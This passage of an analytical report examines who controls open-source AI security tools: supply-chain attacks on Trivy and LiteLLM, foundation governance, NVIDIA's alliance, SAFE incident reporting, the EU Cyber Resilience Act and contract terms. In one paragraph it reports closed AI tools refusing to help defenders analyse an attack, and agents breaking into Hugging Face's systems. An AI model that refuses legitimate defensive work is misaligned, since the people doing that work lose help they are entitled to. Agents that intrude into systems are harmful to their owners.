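GitHub also offers "immutable releases", which are meant to stop an owner, or a thief with the owner's credentials, from changing a release after publication. According to the advisory, this feature protected trivy-action 0.35.0, the only label the attacker didn't move. Aqua's post gives the same explanation but also includes one from the security firm Socket, that the attacker had used 0.35.0 as the base for the malicious code and had a technical reason to leave it alone. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the malicious labels too, so the badge is unreliable.

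Waiting works because people usually find malicious releases quickly. A bank that rebuilt its software with the newest packages once a day, at a random time, would have had about an 11% chance of installing one of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, because they were available for 152 of the day's 1,440 minutes. With a three-day delay, it would not have installed them. If every adopter waited, discovery might take longer, but security researchers scan new packages without waiting for someone to install them. The delay also holds back urgent fixes, so PyPI recommends exempting known security updates.

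A signature shows that a file came from someone with access to the signing system, who may be an attacker. In March, the attacker bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded files directly to PyPI, so a missing signature could have revealed the attack. In October, the attacker used the pipeline, and the malicious files got genuine signatures. The advisory on Trivy also lists a signature among the malicious files, so its instructions for checking an older copy include the signing date as well as the signature.

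Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, typically including the source repository and the build system. LiteLLM planned to add it after the March attack. It could have helped in October if the record had named the malicious repository and adopters had compared it with the one they expected. But if the record had named only LiteLLM's own release system, the release would have looked normal. Few adopters are likely to make this check by hand, so provenance would help most if their installers checked it automatically.

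Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires, and it would have kept the Trivy attack from leading to the LiteLLM attack. A scanner has to read code, but it doesn't need the password for publishing it. LiteLLM now runs its security scans and its publishing in separate environments. A bank can apply the same principle by running a red-teaming tool on a machine that holds only a test key with a low spending limit. If the tool turns out to be malicious, the bank has to replace one key instead of hundreds.

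Requiring two people to approve a release should stop a thief who has stolen one person's credentials. In October the two approvals came from two stolen tokens, so no second person was involved. The office device would have been much harder to steal remotely, but Wang concedes that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the requirement to use it. To make the approval independent, the company would have to enforce the requirement somewhere the owner's GitHub account can't change it.

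## Foundations, alliances and laws that limit a vendor's control

The owner of a security tool has several powers over it and can give some away while keeping the rest. This table shows who usually holds each power under four arrangements.

| Power | Single vendor | Vendor consortium | Neutral foundation | Non-profit or public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The vendor, and outsiders for their own code | Each author's employer; in a fork, also the original company | Each author or employer | The body, and outsiders for their own code |
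| Trademark | The vendor | One member, or a joint legal entity | The foundation | The body |
| Merging code | The vendor's staff | Engineers the members pay | Maintainers, whoever employs them | The body's staff and maintainers it invites |
| Publishing releases | The vendor | Members' engineers | Maintainers | The body |
| Roadmap | The vendor | The members that pay for the work | Maintainers, and in practice their employers | The body, with some influence from its funders |
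| Hosted services | The vendor | Each member sells its own | Any company, often the original vendor | Usually nobody |
| Usage data | The vendor | Each member, for its own customers | Each company, for its own customers | The body, if it collects any |

Control over merging and publishing matters most from day to day because it determines which bugs get fixed. The trademark becomes important in a dispute because its holder keeps the name that adopters search for.

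### One vendor or several: NeMo Guardrails and Opengrep

NVIDIA has every power in the first column over NeMo Guardrails. Outside contributions come under the same Apache licence terms by default. Rivals with connectors in the library can propose changes but have no vote. NVIDIA's sole control has some advantages for adopters, because they know which company to ask about a bug and NVIDIA can fix it without consulting its competitors.

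Opengrep, the fork that Semgrep's rivals started after Semgrep tightened its terms, divides control of the project among the companies that pay for the work. According to heise's *Reaction to Semgrep*, Opengrep's backers guarantee that future improvements won't go behind commercial licences. That is only a promise, but copyright law supports part of it. Semgrep still owns most of the engine's original code, and the fork's members can use it only under the LGPL, so they can't turn the engine into a closed product even if they all agree to. They could still sell new features as separate programs.

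A consortium also depends on its members staying interested. If three of ten companies are bought by firms with their own scanners and stop contributing, the other seven have to pay more or reduce the work. Adopters should find out who holds Opengrep's name and publishing accounts, because a consortium without its own legal entity can't own them.

### A foundation: agentgateway

Agentgateway controls traffic between AI agents and the models, tools and other agents they use. Suppose a bank has separate MCP servers for searching documents, creating support tickets and querying databases. Agentgateway lets the bank manage logins, access rules and logs for all three in one place, so each team doesn't have to set up its own.

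The start-up Solo.io created agentgateway in March 2025 and gave it that August to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects. According to the Agent Security Index, the company moved the project on 4 June 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a newer part of the Linux Foundation. In *Designing agentgateway*, Sun (2026) explains that the company wanted neutral governance from the start and saw the AAIF as a better fit for agent software.

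The AAIF is neutral in the sense that no single company controls it, but large companies have most of the votes. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists these terms:

| Membership | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Role on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
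| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | None, and no vote |

The platinum members founded the AAIF and include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Solo.io. David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that each platinum member also appoints one person to the committee that reviews new projects. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings, but a bank couldn't buy a guaranteed board seat.

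The board mostly sets the budget, strategy and rules for admitting projects. It doesn't write agentgateway's code, over which Solo.io probably still has the most influence. Lin Sun, Solo.io's head of open source, announced the plans for the next twelve months, from a better interface to more guardrails for MCP. Solo.io also sells an enterprise version.

It is hard to tell how much of agentgateway's code comes from outside Solo.io, because the Agentic AI Foundation's two contributor counts don't give each company's share. Its *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* reports more than 300 active contributors from over 60 organisations, but one company could easily have 20 full-time engineers on the project while the others each fixed a bug or two. The foundation's project page lists 704 contributors from 166 organisations, but it dates the first change to December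 2018, more than six years before Solo.io created the project, so these figures probably include people who worked on older code.

Solo.io's employees hold four of the nine seats filled by supporting companies on the steering committee that Istio, a related networking project, announced for 2026. No other company has as many. Two of the four, Sun and John Howard, have also worked on agentgateway. This is only indirect evidence, but it shows how a company can be very influential in a project whose name it doesn't own.

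The transfer still benefits adopters. If a competitor bought Solo.io tomorrow, it would get the engineers and the enterprise product but not the agentgateway name. Something similar happened to Flux, a tool for deploying software that the start-up Weaveworks had given to another Linux Foundation body. Weaveworks shut down in February 2024, and other companies hired some of the maintainers and kept releasing new versions under the same name. Adopters didn't have to find a fork or change their installation commands. But Flux had large users willing to pay for its upkeep, and a foundation can't guarantee that a project will have such users.

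Foundations sometimes slightly overstate what their neutrality achieves. Nalley credits the AAIF's structure with enabling OpenAI and Anthropic to develop MCP Apps, a shared standard for showing interactive screens inside a chat. The standard came out in January 2026, but the two companies had published a joint draft in November 2025, before the AAIF launched, so rivals can evidently cooperate without a foundation if both need the result.

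### A non-profit and a public body: ROOST and Inspect

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that launched in February 2025 to build and maintain free software for online safety. Technology companies and charitable foundations gave it more than $27 million for its first four years. Its backers include OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. One of its tools is Osprey, which Discord wrote to investigate abuse on its own platform and then released through ROOST.

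ROOST sells no detection service, so it has no reason to make its free tools worse than a paid version. But it depends on donors, some of which make the models and platforms its tools are meant to check. Its technology chief's praise for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard may be deserved, but it isn't an independent review. ROOST also runs a community for people who use such models, but only OpenAI decides whether to train a new version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

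The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, in May 2024 under the MIT licence. It develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and taxpayers fund the institute's share of the work. For a bank that wants to compare an OpenAI model with a rival's, Inspect has an important advantage over Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT because its owner doesn't sell models or have a stake in a company that does. Inspect takes more work to set up, since the bank has to choose or write the tests.

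Public ownership has its own risks. A government can cut the institute's budget or change its priorities. In February 2025, for example, it renamed the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus towards security. The institute also needs the laboratories' cooperation to test their unreleased models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. This is a bigger concern for its published judgements than for its testing program, because anyone can read the program's code.

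### NVIDIA's alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for securing AI. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) names 37 partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Eight days later, NVIDIA counted more than 120. Large companies seldom accept serious obligations that quickly, so joining probably committed them to very little. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members.

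Many of the alliance's contributions are tools that members had released before it formed. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists, for example, the company's own NeMo Guardrails and garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Cisco's Project CodeGuard. Others were new, such as NOOA, NVIDIA's research framework for making an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. Contributing a tool in this way doesn't transfer ownership, so NVIDIA still owns NeMo Guardrails and can archive it without asking anyone.

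The alliance also links other vendors' products to NVIDIA's. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source environment for running agents, restricts what an agent can see and do. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on top of OpenShell, and Okta is developing examples of how agents inside OpenShell can log in to business applications. CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models for security work. If OpenShell becomes the usual place to run agents, these companies will depend on NVIDIA's plans for it, much as vendors with connectors in NeMo Guardrails already depend on NVIDIA's plans for that software.

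NVIDIA also gains support for its position on regulation. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions. Companies that run open models themselves need chips, which are NVIDIA's main product. Closed models use many NVIDIA chips too, but Google and Amazon have designed their own. The argument that open models help defenders has some merit regardless of who benefits. When agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, closed AI tools blocked requests to help analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

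In September, NVIDIA moved the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner from the beginning (*NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calls it "a little troubling" that one company had largely directed such a group and expects the move to make others more willing to contribute. The move gives the alliance neutral governance but doesn't change who owns the members' tools.

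### What SAFE would require

The alliance's most concrete proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for confidentially reporting AI security incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted it. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments, and the alliance's website still lists the proposal as a request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*).

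Cybersecurity Dive reports that, under the proposed deadlines, a member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. Legal, security and investigative concerns could delay the report. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings.

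SAFE could help adopters of open-source tools because its reviews would cover suppliers. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, investigators would ask whether a cloud, data or tool provider had undermined a protection that others relied on. A compromised scanner that stole its users' passwords would be a clear example.

SAFE is not binding. The Linux Foundation describes it as a way to learn from incidents without focusing on blame or enforcement, and a company that missed a deadline would presumably face only embarrassment. Meeting the deadlines is riskier because, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports, SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. Still, Julien Soriano, a senior security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

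The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the confidential system that NASA runs for reporting aviation safety problems, and the comparison gives some reason for doubt. Pilots have a strong personal reason to report, because US regulators generally don't fine or suspend them for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days. An AI vendor's lawyers would see no such benefit in SAFE, and they would be most reluctant to share the worst incidents.

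### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, applies to most software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, and it includes penalties for violations. A company that develops a product and markets it under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if the product is free. But the rules for manufacturers don't cover open-source software that its developer doesn't make money from.

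According to the Act's preamble, signs that a supplier is acting commercially include charging for the software, charging more for support than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform for selling other services, and requiring personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

A volunteer's free scanner is therefore exempt, and NVIDIA's paid guardrail service is covered. Many vendors' free tools fall in between. NVIDIA could argue that its NeMo Guardrails library is exempt because it is free and works without an account. Snyk would have a harder time arguing this for Agent Scan, which needs a Snyk account and has a larger version that Snyk sells. If Agent Scan counts as a commercial product, Snyk's analysis servers probably count as part of it, because the Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to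 perform one of its functions.

The duties begin in two main stages:

| From | What manufacturers owe |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reports on vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and on severe incidents: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later |
| 11 December 2027 | Secure design, a list of the software's components, free security updates, and support for at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time |

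Manufacturers send the reports to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027. An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems, and both attacks on LiteLLM fit this definition. The malicious releases of March 2026 came before the duty began, so LiteLLM didn't have to report them under the Act. The second attack's malicious release, version 1.107.0, came out on 21 October, after the duty began. If LiteLLM supplies its gateway commercially in the EU, it probably had to send a warning about that release within a day of learning of it.

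Breaching the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cisco and NVIDIA have to take that risk seriously, though a start-up with no paying customers in Europe may not worry much about it.

The Act sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, which are organisations, other than manufacturers, that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation is probably a steward for agentgateway. A steward has to write and follow a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It can't be fined for breaking these rules. A company that sells a product based on agentgateway is the manufacturer of that product and has the full duties.

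The five-year minimum comes closest to limiting how vendors abandon their tools. If a vendor starts selling a guardrail in the EU in January 2028, it will normally have to fix the guardrail's security flaws until at least January 2033. But it's doubtful that the Act would require the vendor to retrain the guardrail's detection model if new jailbreaks get past it, because poor detection is different from a flaw in the software.

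The Act also doesn't stop an owner from archiving a free tool that it never made money from. Even if the whole Act had already been in force, Palo Alto Networks could have archived LLM Guard, provided that regulators accepted that the free version wasn't commercial. The Act doesn't restrict relicensing or address conflicts of interest, so OpenAI may own a tool that compares its models with its rivals'.

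The Act can make things harder for companies that build archived tools into products for the EU market, because they will have to deal with vulnerabilities in every component, including those that nobody maintains. If a software company sells a chatbot containing LLM Guard in 2028 and someone finds a flaw in LLM Guard, the company must fix the flaw or replace the tool. A bank that uses LLM Guard only internally doesn't have this duty. Software companies therefore have a good reason to avoid abandoned tools or to share the cost of maintaining one.

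### What a contract can add

Adopters who use only the free version have no contract beyond the licence, so they can't demand anything from the vendor. Paying customers can make demands, and the best time to do so is before the first purchase, because the vendor still wants the sale.

Advance notice is the easiest contract term to get. A bank could ask for twelve months' warning before the vendor shuts down a hosted service, stops supporting a detection model or removes a feature the bank uses. The vendor should also have to keep the old version running during that time. Since more than a quarter of the listed agent-security tools have a recorded acquisition, the bank should add a right to end the contract and get a refund if the vendor is sold, especially to one of the bank's other suppliers.

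Source escrow means that a third party holds a copy of the vendor's code and gives it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For an open-source tool, the deposit has to contain the closed parts, such as the analysis service behind a scanner or the model that generates attacks for a red-teaming tool, because the rest is already public. It also needs build instructions and an update with every major release, and someone should check that the software can be built from it. The customer would still need engineers who could run the software.

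A paid edition that runs inside the bank's own network may be a better choice than escrow. If the contract lets the bank keep using the installed version after the vendor closes, the bank would have a working system immediately, but it would no longer receive new test attacks and detection rules.

Data export should cover everything the bank would need to retune a replacement, not just a list of past alerts. The bank should test the export once a year, because an untested one may lack the detector's raw scores.

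EU law already makes it easier for some customers to leave a vendor. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to plan how they would leave suppliers that support critical functions, and their contracts with those suppliers must provide for getting data back. The Data Act lets customers of cloud services switch after at most two months' notice and bans switching fees from 12 January 2027. It probably covers many hosted security products. Neither law helps a bank replace a free library, because the bank has no supply contract for it.

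Small customers have little bargaining power. A vendor may accept special terms from a bank that pays $500,000 a year, but a company paying $5,000 will probably get the standard contract. The smaller company's best protection is a tool that depends less on the vendor.

### What neutrality costs

Sharing control slows decisions. Solo.io submitted agentgateway to the AAIF on 8 April 2026, the technical committee approved it on 13 May and the board on 21 May. Six weeks is reasonable for a one-time decision, but too slow for a guardrail that needs a new rule within hours of an attack. Foundations usually avoid this delay by leaving ordinary changes to the maintainers, but this leaves the company that employs most of them with considerable influence over the project.

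The effect on investment may be more serious. Suppose a new gateway feature costs $300,000 to build and is worth $1 million in total to the companies that sell products based on the gateway. A vendor that controls the gateway and receives 40% of that value, or $400,000, would build the feature. If moving the gateway to a foundation brings in more competitors and cuts the vendor's share to 20%, it would receive only $200,000 and lose money by building the feature alone. Two such vendors could split the cost and each come out $50,000 ahead, but they would first have to agree on what to build.

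A foundation can also bring in help that a vendor couldn't get alone. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that some contributors hesitate to invest in a project that a competitor owns, and it gives its projects free or discounted development services. Whether this help makes up for the weaker incentive depends on what the tool does. In *AAIF Adds AI Gateway to Open Source Project Portfolio*, the foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, says that gateway technology doesn't set vendors apart, so building it many times is a waste. If Gilbert is right, vendors lose little by sharing it.

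Vendors have more to lose by sharing detection models, because they compete on how many attacks they catch. A foundation that took over LLM Guard could have looked after its name and code quite cheaply, but would still have needed a company or donor to pay for better detectors.
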